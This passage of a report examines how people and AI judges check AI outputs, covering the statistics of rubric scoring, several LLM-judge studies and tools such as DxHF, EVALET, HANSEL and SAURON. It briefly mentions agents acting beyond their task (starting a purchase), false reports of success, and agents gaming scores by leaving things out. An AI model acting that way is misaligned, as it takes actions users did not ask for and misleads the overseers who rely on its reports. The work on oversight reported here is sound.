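Averaging works because errors in different scores partly cancel out, and simple algebra shows how much. Suppose that an overseer scores *n* criteria, that the error in each score has standard deviation *s*, and that the errors in any two scores have correlation *r*. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing the scores by *n* to get their average divides the variance by *n*², so

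variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

and the standard deviation of the error in the average is

*s* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*].

The table gives this error for *s* = 1.

| Number of criteria | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
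| No limit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Averaging judgments on four criteria halves the error if the mistakes are independent, but removes only 16% of it if the correlation between them is 0.6. Using 30 criteria instead of four raises that reduction only to about 22%, because the error can never fall below *s*√*r*, where *s* is the error of a single judgment and *r* is the correlation. The halo effect produces this kind of correlation.

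An overall verdict may be less error-prone than a score on any single criterion, so averaging separate scores doesn't always give a better result. If the verdict's error is 0.8 times that of a single score, the average of four scores is more accurate when their errors are independent (0.50) but less accurate when the correlation between them is 0.6 (0.84). The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.52. Few overseers know how correlated their own errors are, but they can lower the correlation by scoring all the plans for cost before scoring any of them for variety, which makes their impression of one plan less likely to affect all its scores.

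### Why long checklists reject good work

When work must meet every criterion, adding criteria makes the overall verdict on sound work less reliable, because one wrong judgment is enough to reject it. If an overseer judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of judging four criteria all correctly is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With thirty criteria, it is 0.9³⁰, or 4%.

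| | 4 hard requirements | 30 hard requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts correct | 66% | 4% |
| Sound output wrongly rejected | 34% | 96% |
| Output with one fault rejected | 93% | 99.5% |

The catch rate in the bottom row is high because, with thirty criteria, the overseer rejects nearly everything, often for faults that don't exist. To keep the false alarm rate at 10%, they would have to judge each criterion correctly 99.6% of the time.

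The same thirty verdicts are much more useful as an average. The share of criteria the overseer marks as met has a random error of only about 5.5 percentage points. It is also biased, since a perfect output would score 90% on average. Correlated errors make this average less reliable but make it more likely that the whole list is right. If all the mistakes fell on the same outputs, the whole list would be right 90% of the time.

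Rechecking failed items makes a long list of requirements more workable. If each check is 90% accurate, a sound output with thirty requirements gets three false failures on average, which take little time to recheck. If the second check is equally accurate and independent of the first, and a failure counts only when both checks agree, the chance that a sound output is failed on at least one requirement drops from 96% to 26%. However, the overseer then confirms a real fault 81% of the time instead of 90%. People who recheck their own work tend to repeat their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller unless somebody else did the rechecking.

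### AI judges and missing content

AI judges allow much larger comparisons, because they can assess the same answer in several ways without getting tired or remembering their first verdict, but the results may not apply to people. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave AI judges a question, a reference answer and a second answer, which they had to label as supported by the reference, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

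Zhang tested four sets of instructions:

- Holistic: give one verdict, with correctness, completeness and unsupported detail in mind.
- Claims in the answer: list every claim the answer makes and check each against the reference.
- Claims in the reference: list every claim in the reference and check whether the answer covers it.
- Both lists.

The questions came from three existing collections, with 200 questions and 400 answers from each. In TruthfulQA, the wrong answers are mostly popular misconceptions. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers. The table shows how often one of the judges, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the expected label.

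| Instructions | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 97.0% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| Claims in the answer | 97.5% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| Claims in the reference | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Both lists | 98.0% | 90.0% | 98.3% |

Across four judges, the holistic instructions beat a check of the answer's claims by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points on ASQA and by 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI. On TruthfulQA, the claim check did better by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges.

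Partial answers explain most of this. Zhang made them by keeping half of the correct content, so every claim in them could be true, and a judge that checks only those claims finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1, checking this way, recognised 16% of the partial answers in ASQA. When it went through the claims in the reference instead, it recognised 87%, because it had a list of what the answer should contain. TruthfulQA has no partial answers. Its wrong answers contradict the reference, and checking each claim is well suited to finding that.

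The holistic instructions mentioned completeness, while the main instructions for checking claims did not. This difference could have explained the gap on ASQA, but the gap remained when Zhang added completeness to the claim-checking instructions in a smaller test.

The ranking also depends on whether incompleteness counts as a fault. Zhang personally labelled 60 of the answers and disagreed with the expected label on nine, all correct but incomplete answers from ASQA. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date Congress passed it. With these nine labelled as supported, checking the answer's claims ranked first for all three judges tested, and checking the reference's claims ranked last. No two methods differed by more than four answers out of 60, so the test shows that the order can change but not which method people would prefer.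 In another test, with answers written by AI models, judges who worked through the reference rejected most of the supposedly complete answers as incomplete, though some of those probably did leave something out.

None of these instructions called for a separate score on each criterion. The holistic judge was given the criteria and returned a single verdict, a middle option that a human overseer could also use.

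*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) compared separate scores with a single one. An AI judge assessed answers to legal questions for precision (the share of an answer's claims that the reference supports) and recall (the share of required points that the answer covers). A score combining the two had a correlation of 0.78 with lawyers' assessments, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one score from 0 to 4.

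This contrast exaggerates the benefit of separating the scores. The lawyers' assessments combined precision and recall, so a judge that did the same had an advantage. Two other AI methods that scored precision and recall reached only 0.42 and 0.48. The more successful method drew up a list of required points for each question, and that list probably accounts for more of the gain than separating the scores does.

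Separate scores did show differences in completeness and precision that the single score hid. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best overall marks and covered nearly all the required points in a typical answer, but the reference supported fewer than half of the model's claims. A smaller model trained on legal texts got the worst overall marks and was less complete, but it was slightly more precise, so a lawyer who has to check every citation might still prefer it.

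### How accurate parts produce a wrong whole

An overseer can judge every criterion correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, most simply because the list omits something important. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI judge for agents that carry out tasks on websites. In one example, an agent that had to compare shipping costs for a car part at two shops also put the part in the shopping cart. Few people would think to include "does not start buying the product" as a criterion for a price comparison, so the judge separately checks for unrequested actions after the agent has finished.

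A list of criteria can also include things the user didn't ask for. In one task, agents had to find a concert and the artists' songs, but the AI-written rubric also required ticket information and links, so agents that had done the task lost points. A different error occurred when the AI judge wrote the rubric and scored the agent in one step, because it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Rosset and colleagues therefore had it write the rubric before it saw the agent's work.

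Interactions between criteria are harder to deal with. Suppose a museum in the visit plan has a step-free side entrance that closes at noon, while its main entrance has stairs and stays open until six. The plan schedules the visit for three o'clock. It passes on opening hours, because the museum is open, and on step-free access, because there is a step-free entrance, but a visitor in a wheelchair cannot get in. The fault appears only when somebody checks both criteria together. A better criterion ("every visitor can enter at the planned time") would catch the fault, but the organiser has to foresee the problem to write that criterion.

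When criteria depend on one another, an agent can also lose points twice for one mistake. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a rubric that first asks an agent to identify the correct neighbourhood and then to search for hotels there. An agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood and searches it competently fails both criteria. If the rubric has four equally weighted criteria, the agent loses half the points instead of a quarter. To avoid this, the researchers judged each step by whether it was reasonable given what the agent believed at the time.

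This solution works for scoring how well the agent worked, but not for deciding whether to use the result. In another task, the agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. Under the corrected rubric, it loses points only for the wrong choice, yet its answer is useless. The researchers therefore kept a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An overseer could likewise use the scores to see what went wrong and the overall verdict to decide whether to accept the output.

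Human annotators agreed more on this overall verdict than on rubric scores. On 106 tasks, kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.57 for whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and 0.36 for their rubric scores, converted to pass or fail at a cut-off of 0.8. The cut-off explains part of this gap, because it turns a small difference, such as 0.78 versus 0.82, into a disagreement. People can also reasonably differ over how much credit an agent deserves for trying, while it is often clear that a user didn't get what they wanted.

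One annotator admitted giving too much credit to work that looked mostly correct. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. The agent set all the right filters, and the annotator's first instinct was to trust the result, but the list showed a cheaper car. Someone adding up points for each correct filter could easily make the same mistake.

### When the parts fail together

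In the first section's example, six opening times were wrong because they all came from the same outdated website. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a more serious case, in which ten AI-written research papers each suggest that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is wrong, their conclusions may all be wrong.

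As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of the ten papers has a 20% chance of wrongly finding an unsafe system safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes every paper find the system safe, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, however carefully each was written.

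Errors can be linked through the AI systems that do the work, the people who review it, or methods that everyone shares. According to the paper, some links involve a whole group of results even though no two are correlated, so comparing pairs would miss them. Relying on a few key papers makes the links simpler, but then someone must be trusted to choose those papers. The paper's argument is theoretical and includes no experiment. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary checklist, because an overseer who misunderstands what the user wanted will apply that misunderstanding to every criterion.

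### 2,464 verdicts from investment bankers

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, built BankerVerifierBench, a set of expert verdicts on separate criteria. It uses 24 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet and presenting the result in slides. They take a banker five hours on average. An AI agent completed each task, and experts judged its work against an expert-written rubric with 67 to 128 yes-or-no criteria.

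Two practising investment bankers independently judged every criterion by opening the agent's files. A senior reviewer then settled their disagreements and corrected other mistakes. The agents met 66.3% of the criteria. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82, which is far higher than the agreement among the clinicians who rated the harm of medical decisions. Many of the criteria leave little room for opinion, such as one that requires a figure to be within 5% of $102.1 billion. Writing the rubric took expertise, but someone who couldn't have written it might still be able to check that figure.

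Even so, the bankers disagreed on about eight criteria per task. If disagreements were spread at random, two bankers would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of agreeing on every criterion for a task. Expert verdicts this consistent are reliable enough for a weighted total, but if failing any one of a hundred criteria meant rejection, the outcome would often depend on which banker checked the output.

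Dücker and colleagues compared four AI judges with the final verdicts and found them wrong on 9.2%, 10.3%, 11.1% and 18.5% of criteria. The bankers' average error rate must have been at least 4%, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The best AI judge, which the researchers built themselves, may therefore have made about twice as many mistakes as a banker, or somewhat fewer than that if the senior reviewer often overruled verdicts on which both bankers agreed.

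The AI judges' errors depended on the kind of check. All of them did fairly well at confirming that a figure matched its source, with errors between 4.8% and 11.8%. They did much worse at tracing a value from one part of the work to another (14.1% to 28.8%) and at judging visual presentation (16.1% to 25.0%). Tracing a value means comparing two places that may each look correct, as in the example of the museum with two entrances.

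The researchers also varied how many criteria their AI judge assessed in one session, which comes close to testing whether judging them separately helps. To measure how well the judge found unmet criteria, they used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the judge catches more of them and falls when it raises more false alarms.

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost of judging all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
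| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Judging the criteria in smaller groups helped slightly, down to groups of 16. Going smaller than that nearly tripled the cost for no gain. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them. An AI judge that has already opened a spreadsheet can use what it learned for the next criterion. A person can do the same, and would waste a lot of time rereading a long report for each criterion.

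The bankers judged individual criteria and not whole pieces of work, so nobody can use the set to test whether a weighted total agrees with a banker's opinion of whether the work is fit to send to a client. Asking both bankers for that opinion on each task would have added 48 verdicts to the 4,928 they gave.

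## Does breaking an output into claims or tying scores to passages help people check it?

The bankers in the previous section had to open an agent's spreadsheets and slides before they could judge any criterion. Software can do some of this searching by splitting an output into short claims for people to check one at a time, or by linking a score to the passage it is based on. Researchers have tested three such systems with people, each on a different task: choosing the better of two answers, finding mistakes in an AI judge's scores, and deciding whether a web agent's answer is right.

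### Comparing two answers claim by claim

Someone comparing two long answers has to read both, remember the first while reading the second, and match up the parts that cover the same point. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does the matching. They took the idea from the decomposition principle in judgement research. The interface prepares the answers in three steps:

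1. GPT-4o breaks every sentence into claims that each hold one piece of information. A sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them.
2. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, from 0 to 1, and the interface prints less relevant claims in paler grey.
3. The interface draws links between claims in the two answers that are close in meaning and labels each link with a keyword. Pointing at a claim highlights its counterparts.

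The full answers stay available, and people can sort the claims by relevance or leave them in their original order.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers simulated annotators on 50 pairs of answers. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of either the whole answers or their separate claims, and a formula turned the scores *s*(A) and *s*(B) into a choice:

P(A preferred) = e^(β*s*(A)) / (e^(β*s*(A)) + e^(β*s*(B)))

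The number β sets how closely the simulated annotator's choice follows the scores. At 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at 10 it nearly always picks the answer with the higher score. When β was below 2, which represents the least reliable annotators, they chose more accurately from claims than from whole answers. At every level of β, they chose most accurately from claims with relevance scores and links.

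The arithmetic may have produced some of this advantage. The published formula adds up the claim scores, so ten claims can total 10, while a whole answer can score at most 1. If β is 1 and two whole answers score 0.8 and 0.7, the simulated annotator picks the better one 52% of the time. With ten claims per answer and the same average scores, the totals would be 8 and 7, and that alone would raise the figure to 73%. However, the paper's text describes the claim score as an average, so the researchers may have divided by the number of claims, which would remove this effect.

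The test with people is better evidence. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side view, choosing the more helpful answer each time. The researchers scored each choice against the preference that crowdworkers had recorded when Anthropic collected the answers for a public dataset.

People agreed with the reference 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029). This is a gain of 4.7 percentage points, which the paper reports as 4.7%, and a relative improvement of 7.6%. DxHF also took 18 seconds longer per comparison on average. At these rates, it yields one additional correct choice about every 21 comparisons, which together take a little over six minutes longer.

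The extra time DxHF takes compares well with the time needed to ask more people. If three people used the plain view and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 67% of the time, roughly as often as one person with DxHF. But the two additional people would need at least 20 seconds together, since the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 10 seconds on a comparison, and most people probably took much longer.

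### Who benefited, and on which questions

The gain was larger, at 6.4 points (p = 0.006), when the researchers excluded participants who gave the highest certainty rating. This left 138 of the 160, so the "less certain" group includes most of the sample. If the researchers excluded these participants entirely, and not just their most confident answers, the other 22 must have done about 6 points worse with DxHF, though 22 people are too few to establish that it harmed them. Participants also rated their certainty after using each interface, so an interface that changes how certain people feel also changes who ends up in the group.

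The accuracy figures measure agreement with the original crowdworkers, so a participant who preferred the more truthful of two answers would be marked wrong if the crowdworkers had preferred the friendlier one. Random mistakes by the crowdworkers would make the benefit of DxHF look smaller than it was. If the crowdworkers and the participants were equally error-prone and made independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 61.6% would mean that each was right about 74% of the time, and the true gain from DxHF would be nearly 10 points. Shared mistakes would have the opposite effect, because participants who fell for the same polished but poor answer as the crowdworkers would count as accurate.

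Shi and colleagues excluded from their experiment conversations that called for professional knowledge, such as one about how a rock turns into a crystal. They also excluded short answers and pairs that differed much in length. The ten remaining pairs were all on subjects that ordinary people could judge for themselves. The experiment therefore suggests that DxHF helps people compare long texts, but it does not show whether DxHF helps someone who lacks the knowledge to tell which text is right.

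DxHF gives such a person little evidence about whether a claim is true. If a museum is open on Mondays in one plan and closed in the other, a link between the two claims makes the conflict easy to see, but nothing on the screen shows which claim is correct. If both plans contain the same mistake, the link may even seem to confirm it.

Shi and colleagues also tested which features mattered. In this test, 36 new participants made three comparisons with each of three versions. The table shows counts converted from the published percentages.

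| Version | Correct choices, out of 108 | Usefulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 72 | 4.31 |
| Without links between claims | 71 | 3.94 |
| Without fading by relevance | 68 | 3.81 |

The usefulness ratings differed significantly across the three versions (p = 0.02), but people made only one fewer correct choice without the links. They may like a feature that does little for their accuracy, or 108 choices may be too few to reveal a small benefit. Every version split the answers into claims, so the comparison can't measure how much the splitting helped.

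Shi and colleagues say that DxHF does not suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, which depend on the text as a whole. One participant liked the deeper analysis but warned that people might stop reading the answers in full. Fading the less relevant claims adds to this risk because a claim can be important even if it has little to do with the question. In a visit plan, a reminder to bring passports may have little to do with the request for museums and restaurants, so it would appear in pale grey even if the group could not get in without them.

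### Do claims keep their meaning?

A list of claims is useful only if it keeps the original text's meaning. Two manual checks suggest that AI models now split text fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated its source, and 13 others (3.2%) were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which concerns answers to animal health questions, checked 120 passages and found problems in 11. The meaning had shifted slightly in five of these, and correcting all 11 hardly changed the software's scores.

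These are small checks by people who built the systems, and even a slight change in meaning can matter a lot for a hard requirement. A faithful split can also separate facts that belong together. In the previous section's example, one claim could say that the entrance is step-free and another that it closes at noon. An organiser who checks the first claim and marks the access requirement as met may never connect it with the closing time.

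The number of claims is a more practical obstacle, since the 15 answers produced about 27 each. An overseer who spent one minute looking up each claim would need almost half an hour per answer, so a full check makes sense only where mistakes have serious consequences. Otherwise, the overseer has to choose which claims to check, and needs to know something about the subject to choose well.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), which is based on work with AI systems that check facts, offers the hypothesis that splitting a text into claims should help only if each claim comes with its own evidence and the verdicts on the claims are reliable. Otherwise, a mistake about one claim can spread to the verdict on the whole text. The same reasoning plausibly applies to people, and it would explain why a list of claims alone does little for a non-expert, who needs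 a source to check each one against.

### Linking a score to the words behind it

When an AI judge has already scored an output, the overseer instead has to find what in the output led to the score. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an explanation of T cells, a kind of immune cell, written for a young child. The explanation uses simple words but describes the cells as "shooting their special microscopic guns", so it might get a middling score for age appropriateness. Someone who sees only the score has to read the whole explanation to find this phrase and work out that it is the problem.

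EVALET, a tool for people who develop AI applications, attaches each judgement to a specific phrase. In one example, it labels a phrase about guns as personification, which counts in favour of the text for engagement because it helps hold a child's interest. It labels the same phrase as war imagery, which counts against the text for age appropriateness. The developer can see that deleting the guns would make the text more appropriate for children but might make it less engaging, a trade-off they could not see from two separate scores.

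In EVALET, an AI judge extracts every passage from an output that might be relevant to each criterion. It explains its assessment of each passage, adds a short label describing what the passage does, and rates it positive or negative. EVALET then groups similar labels from many outputs on a map. For example, cells that shoot guns and cells that move like armoured tanks appear close together despite the different wording. If the judge has rated one positive and the other negative, the developer has found an inconsistency and can give the judge a corrected example to follow next time.

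The score for a criterion is the share of its passages that the judge rated positive:

score = positive passages / (positive passages + negative passages)

Every passage counts equally, so one serious fault can lower the score less than several trivial ones. Suppose a visit plan gives opening hours for ten venues, and nine are right but the tenth is the closed museum. It scores 90%. A second plan gets three closing times wrong by ten minutes each, which affects nobody, and scores 70%. Padding also raises the score. A text with one serious fault scores 80% if it has four good passages and 95% if it has 19, although the fault is just as serious.

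Kim and colleagues found this weakness in their own tests, which asked the judge to predict which of two answers people had preferred. Scores based on passages were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for an ordinary score from 1 to 5. Part of the gain came from distinguishing between poor answers that the ordinary judge gave the same low score. But on a set of deliberately difficult pairs, the passage scores were right only 55.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some failures happened because the judge ignored how much each passage mattered. It also called several sentences harmful in an answer about how to pop a balloon by stabbing it.

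### What ten practitioners found

Kim and colleagues' user study compared EVALET with an interface that gave each text a single score and a written justification. The ten participants had all worked on research or development projects with language models. Each reviewed 100 short horror stories with one interface and 100 advertisements with the other. They had 15 minutes per set to list problems in the AI-written texts and in the AI judge's evaluations.

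The second interface also highlighted the relevant passages, so the experiment tested only whether a separate label, rating and reason for each highlighted passage helps, not whether highlighting does. The strategy-game experiment with saliency maps and reward bars did test highlighting, as one of its aids.

| Distinct problems listed per person | One verdict per text | One verdict per passage | p-value |
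|---|---|---|---|
| In the judge's evaluations | 2.30 | 3.40 | 0.04 |
| In the texts themselves | 3.60 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| Total | 5.90 | 6.10 | not reported |

The first row gives the paper's headline result, that EVALET helped people find 48% more problems with the evaluations. The second row shows that they found fewer problems with the texts themselves, though that difference could be due to chance. In total, people listed about the same number of problems with both interfaces, so EVALET may mainly have shifted their attention from the texts to the judge. That shift would help a developer who is testing an AI judge, but not an overseer who has to approve the text itself.

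Participants rated the problems they found in the texts as easier to act on with EVALET (5.1 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.04). One said the problems they had found with the other interface seemed to be model limitations that no feedback would fix. This fits what the tool provides, since a developer can learn what to change from "this exclamation sounds forced" but not from "the writing is poor".

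The number of problems participants listed doesn't show what share of the wrong evaluations they caught, because no reference judgement established which evaluations were wrong. Participants listed whatever they disagreed with or found inconsistent. The criteria, horror atmosphere and emotional effect, are matters of taste, so a participant's view and the judge's evaluation could differ and both be reasonable. It is also unclear how far the result applies to lay overseers, since all ten participants knew how language models behave and were used to looking for patterns in their output. An ordinary user usually has one answer to check and no map of a hundred others to compare it with.

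Verdicts on passages did not reliably make the judge easier to correct. After participants revised its instructions, the judge handled 77% of the advertisement test cases properly with EVALET and 73% with the other interface. For the horror stories, the figures were 25% and 38%. Only five people did each task with each interface, so Kim and colleagues did not test these differences. They suspect that EVALET did worse on the stories because it made people submit whole passages as examples, often several sentences long, when the problem was only a few words. With the other interface, people could select just the words they meant.

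Several participants also said they lost sight of structure, coherence and context when they worked through passages. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with passages to refine the criteria and then going back to the whole texts.

### Following the pages behind an agent's answer

A person who asks a web agent for the cheapest student flat in Detroit gets back an address, which doesn't show whether the agent searched the right city, applied the student filter or sorted by price. The full log of the agent's actions shows this, but most of it is irrelevant. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 logs and found an average of 12.3 steps and 5.2 page visits per task, of which only 3.1 steps and 2.2 page visits mattered for checking the answer. The rest included failed attempts, loading screens and abandoned searches.

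HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages the answer depends on. It then reopens each page as the agent left it, with the same filters and search terms, and outlines the relevant parts in red. The pages are live, so the user can correct a mistake there. In one example, the agent had searched Highland Park instead of Detroit but had set everything else correctly. The user can see the wrong location, type in Detroit and read off the right answer without repeating the other steps.

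Fourteen people from a university tried this on eight tasks, four of which the agent had got wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks, and for the other half they had the agent's answer and ordinary links to the pages it had visited. Both versions included the full log. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the answer they believed was correct. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

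| | Answer and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on correctly answered tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and was about the same when the researchers included tasks that people got wrong. Much of it came from how people worked. With ordinary links, they often went back and forth between the log and their own browser, repeating the agent's search one filter at a time. With HANSEL, they completed half of the correctly answered tasks without opening another browser window. They also found that the work took less effort, and rated HANSEL higher for understanding the answer, checking it, spotting problems and correcting them.

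HANSEL's effect on accuracy is uncertain. Overall, participants submitted the correct answer in 82.1% of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference of four answers that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Participants who noticed a mistake but could not find the right answer in time also counted as incorrect, so these figures don't measure error detection alone.

Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy did. People using HANSEL still failed to submit the right answer in about a third of the tasks that the agent got wrong, yet they felt far surer of their answers overall. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected steps. A red outline around a filter shows that the agent applied it, but the person still has to check whether it was the right filter.

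The study's conditions probably encouraged careful work, because a researcher was present throughout and participants knew their job was to submit correct answers. At home, people might look less closely at neatly presented evidence. The study's remote-control software also made the embedded pages hard to read, which may have reduced HANSEL's advantage.

The tasks, such as sorting flats by price, needed no special knowledge. HANSEL makes it less tedious to check work that people could do themselves. A non-expert checking a medical or legal answer may quickly find the right paragraph in the source but not understand it.

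In another experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a PDF document, in some cases with passages that a search program had picked out. The passages made checking faster and were a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple questions. For harder questions, the researchers thought people might judge more accurately if they were sent to the whole document. Complicated answers often depend on definitions or exceptions several pages away, which a search for similar words can miss.

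### A receipt for every verdict

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAURON, an AI judge that marks each criterion in a rubric "met" or "unmet" and lists the evidence for each verdict.

In the running example for SAURON, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that the report is done. One criterion requires the report's total for Amazon purchases to match the user's account data. SAURON finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent retrieved, so it marks the criterion unmet and cites both places. A person with no training in finance could open the two records and confirm that the numbers differ.

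SAURON builds a receipt in stages. One part searches the files and the agent's log, then proposes claims, each with the exact location of its source. A second part fetches the source and rejects any claim it does not support. This part compares exact values mechanically, and for claims that need interpretation, it gives a language model only the claim and the cited text. A third part accepts a verdict only if the surviving claims support it. This guards against a judge that accepts an agent's own report of success.

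SAURON scored 0.96 on F1 against human annotators' verdicts on 2,586 criteria from 100 tasks. F1 combines catching unmet criteria with avoiding false alarms. The judge that did best on the bankers' tasks scored 0.92. In a second test, the researchers planted faults in the records of other tasks, such as a claim that the agent had done something it had not. SAURON caught 97% of the faults, with a false alarm rate of 2%. In a smaller test, switching off the check on claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by 40%.

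These results describe an AI judge. People supplied the reference verdicts, but the published evaluation does not test whether the receipts help anyone check the agent's work or catch the judge's mistakes. HANSEL's results suggest that receipts would help people check faster, but could also make them more confident without making them much more accurate.

Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 criteria on which SAURON and the annotators disagreed. In 62 of them, the disagreement was about what the criterion required rather than about the facts. SAURON usually applied the wording more strictly, for instance by failing an output over one subclause when the annotators thought the output met the criterion overall. A receipt can show an overseer which facts the judge relied on, but the overseer still has to decide how strictly to apply the criterion.

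### Which faults each system brings to light

The four systems would help with different problems in the visit plan. The table summarises what each makes visible, judging by its design. The user studies did not measure how often people caught these kinds of fault.

| System | What the overseer sees | Fault it can expose | Fault it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DxHF | Matching claims from two answers | A statement that the other answer contradicts | A mistake in both answers |
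| EVALET | The passages behind an AI judge's score | A passage that the judge misread or rated inconsistently | A fault in a passage that the judge did not extract |
| HANSEL | The web pages behind an agent's answer | A wrong search setting, or an answer with no source | A better option on a page that the agent never opened |
| SAURON | The evidence for each verdict | A report of success that the records contradict | A problem that no criterion covers |

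HANSEL can help users spot an unsupported answer. When asked for the closest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from what its model had learned in training rather than from a web page. Zhang and colleagues point out that HANSEL would then display no evidence pages, so the user could infer that the answer may be right but has no source. They did not test whether people notice the missing pages or understand what their absence means.

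A cited passage can also be real but irrelevant. A plan may link its statement about step-free access to a sentence on the museum's website about a lift between the first and second floors. The source exists and the quotation is accurate, but the lift doesn't help a visitor who can't get up the steps at the entrance. The organiser has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the statement, which is harder in a field they don't know.

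### Faults outside the marked passages

All of these systems rely on a language model to decide what to show, and it sometimes leaves out something that matters. In a test of EVALET, the judge picked up about 90% of the sentences in which people had marked errors. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that annotators considered necessary, so it missed about 29 of 211. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users can't detect such gaps without going through the output themselves, and suggest a separate map of the passages that the judge never assessed.

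A little algebra shows when incomplete marking does more harm than good. Let *r* be the share of faults that the software marks. Suppose that people catch a share *h* of the marked faults and a share *u* of the unmarked ones. Their overall catch rate is then

*rh* + (1 − *r*)*u*

Marking helps only if the overall catch rate with marks is higher than *c*, the catch rate of people who read without them. For example, suppose people catch 60% of faults unaided. With marks, they catch 75% of the marked faults (*h*) but only 20% of the others (*u*), because they skim the unmarked text. If the software marks 90% of the faults, the overall catch rate rises to 69.5%. If it marks 70%, the rate falls to 58.5%. To break even, the software must mark (*c* − *u*)/(*h* − *u*) of the faults, or about 73%.

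The numbers are invented, and none of the three user studies was designed to measure *h* and *u* separately. But the formula shows why the software's accuracy alone cannot predict whether it will help. A tool that marks 90% of faults could still lower the catch rate if people who used to read everything carefully began to read only the passages it marks.

### Why omissions are so hard to see

Content missing from the output is a harder problem than a missing highlight, because highlights, labels and links can only attach to text that is there. If a plan never mentions that the museum requires advance booking, it has no sentence about booking for DxHF to split off or EVALET to rate. Every statement in the plan can be true, relevant and well supported, and ten people could still be refused entry because they hadn't booked.

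Scores based on passages can reward omissions. EVALET's formula counts a wrong statement about booking in a plan as a negative passage. Deleting the statement raises the score, although the organiser is no better informed. An agent trained to maximise such a score would learn to leave out anything it might get wrong.

To notice an omission, the overseer needs a list of what the output should contain. The AI judges in the previous section recognised most incomplete answers only when they worked through such a list. SAURON's rubric is one such list. SAURON does not treat an empty search as proof that something is absent, because the search may have covered the wrong place. To establish that an agent never used a particular tool, it checks every recorded tool call. If a criterion contains a word such as "all" or "every", a "met" verdict needs evidence that covers the whole set. If SAURON runs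 out of time or money before deciding, it marks the criterion unmet and notes that evidence is missing.

A rubric helps people find only the omissions its writer thought of, and non-experts are the least likely to think of them. For example, an organiser who has never taken a group to a museum may not know that group bookings exist, and a patient asking about two medicines may not know that the answer should also have covered a third one they take.

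A second answer can help people notice what the first leaves out. In DxHF, a claim in one answer with no link to the other may be something the other omitted. If the organiser asks for two plans and only one mentions booking, the unlinked claim is a reason to look into booking, even if the organiser had never considered it. Shi and colleagues designed the links to make comparison easier and did not test whether they help people find omissions. The method also cannot reveal anything that both answers leave out, and two plans from the same AI system may well have the same gaps.

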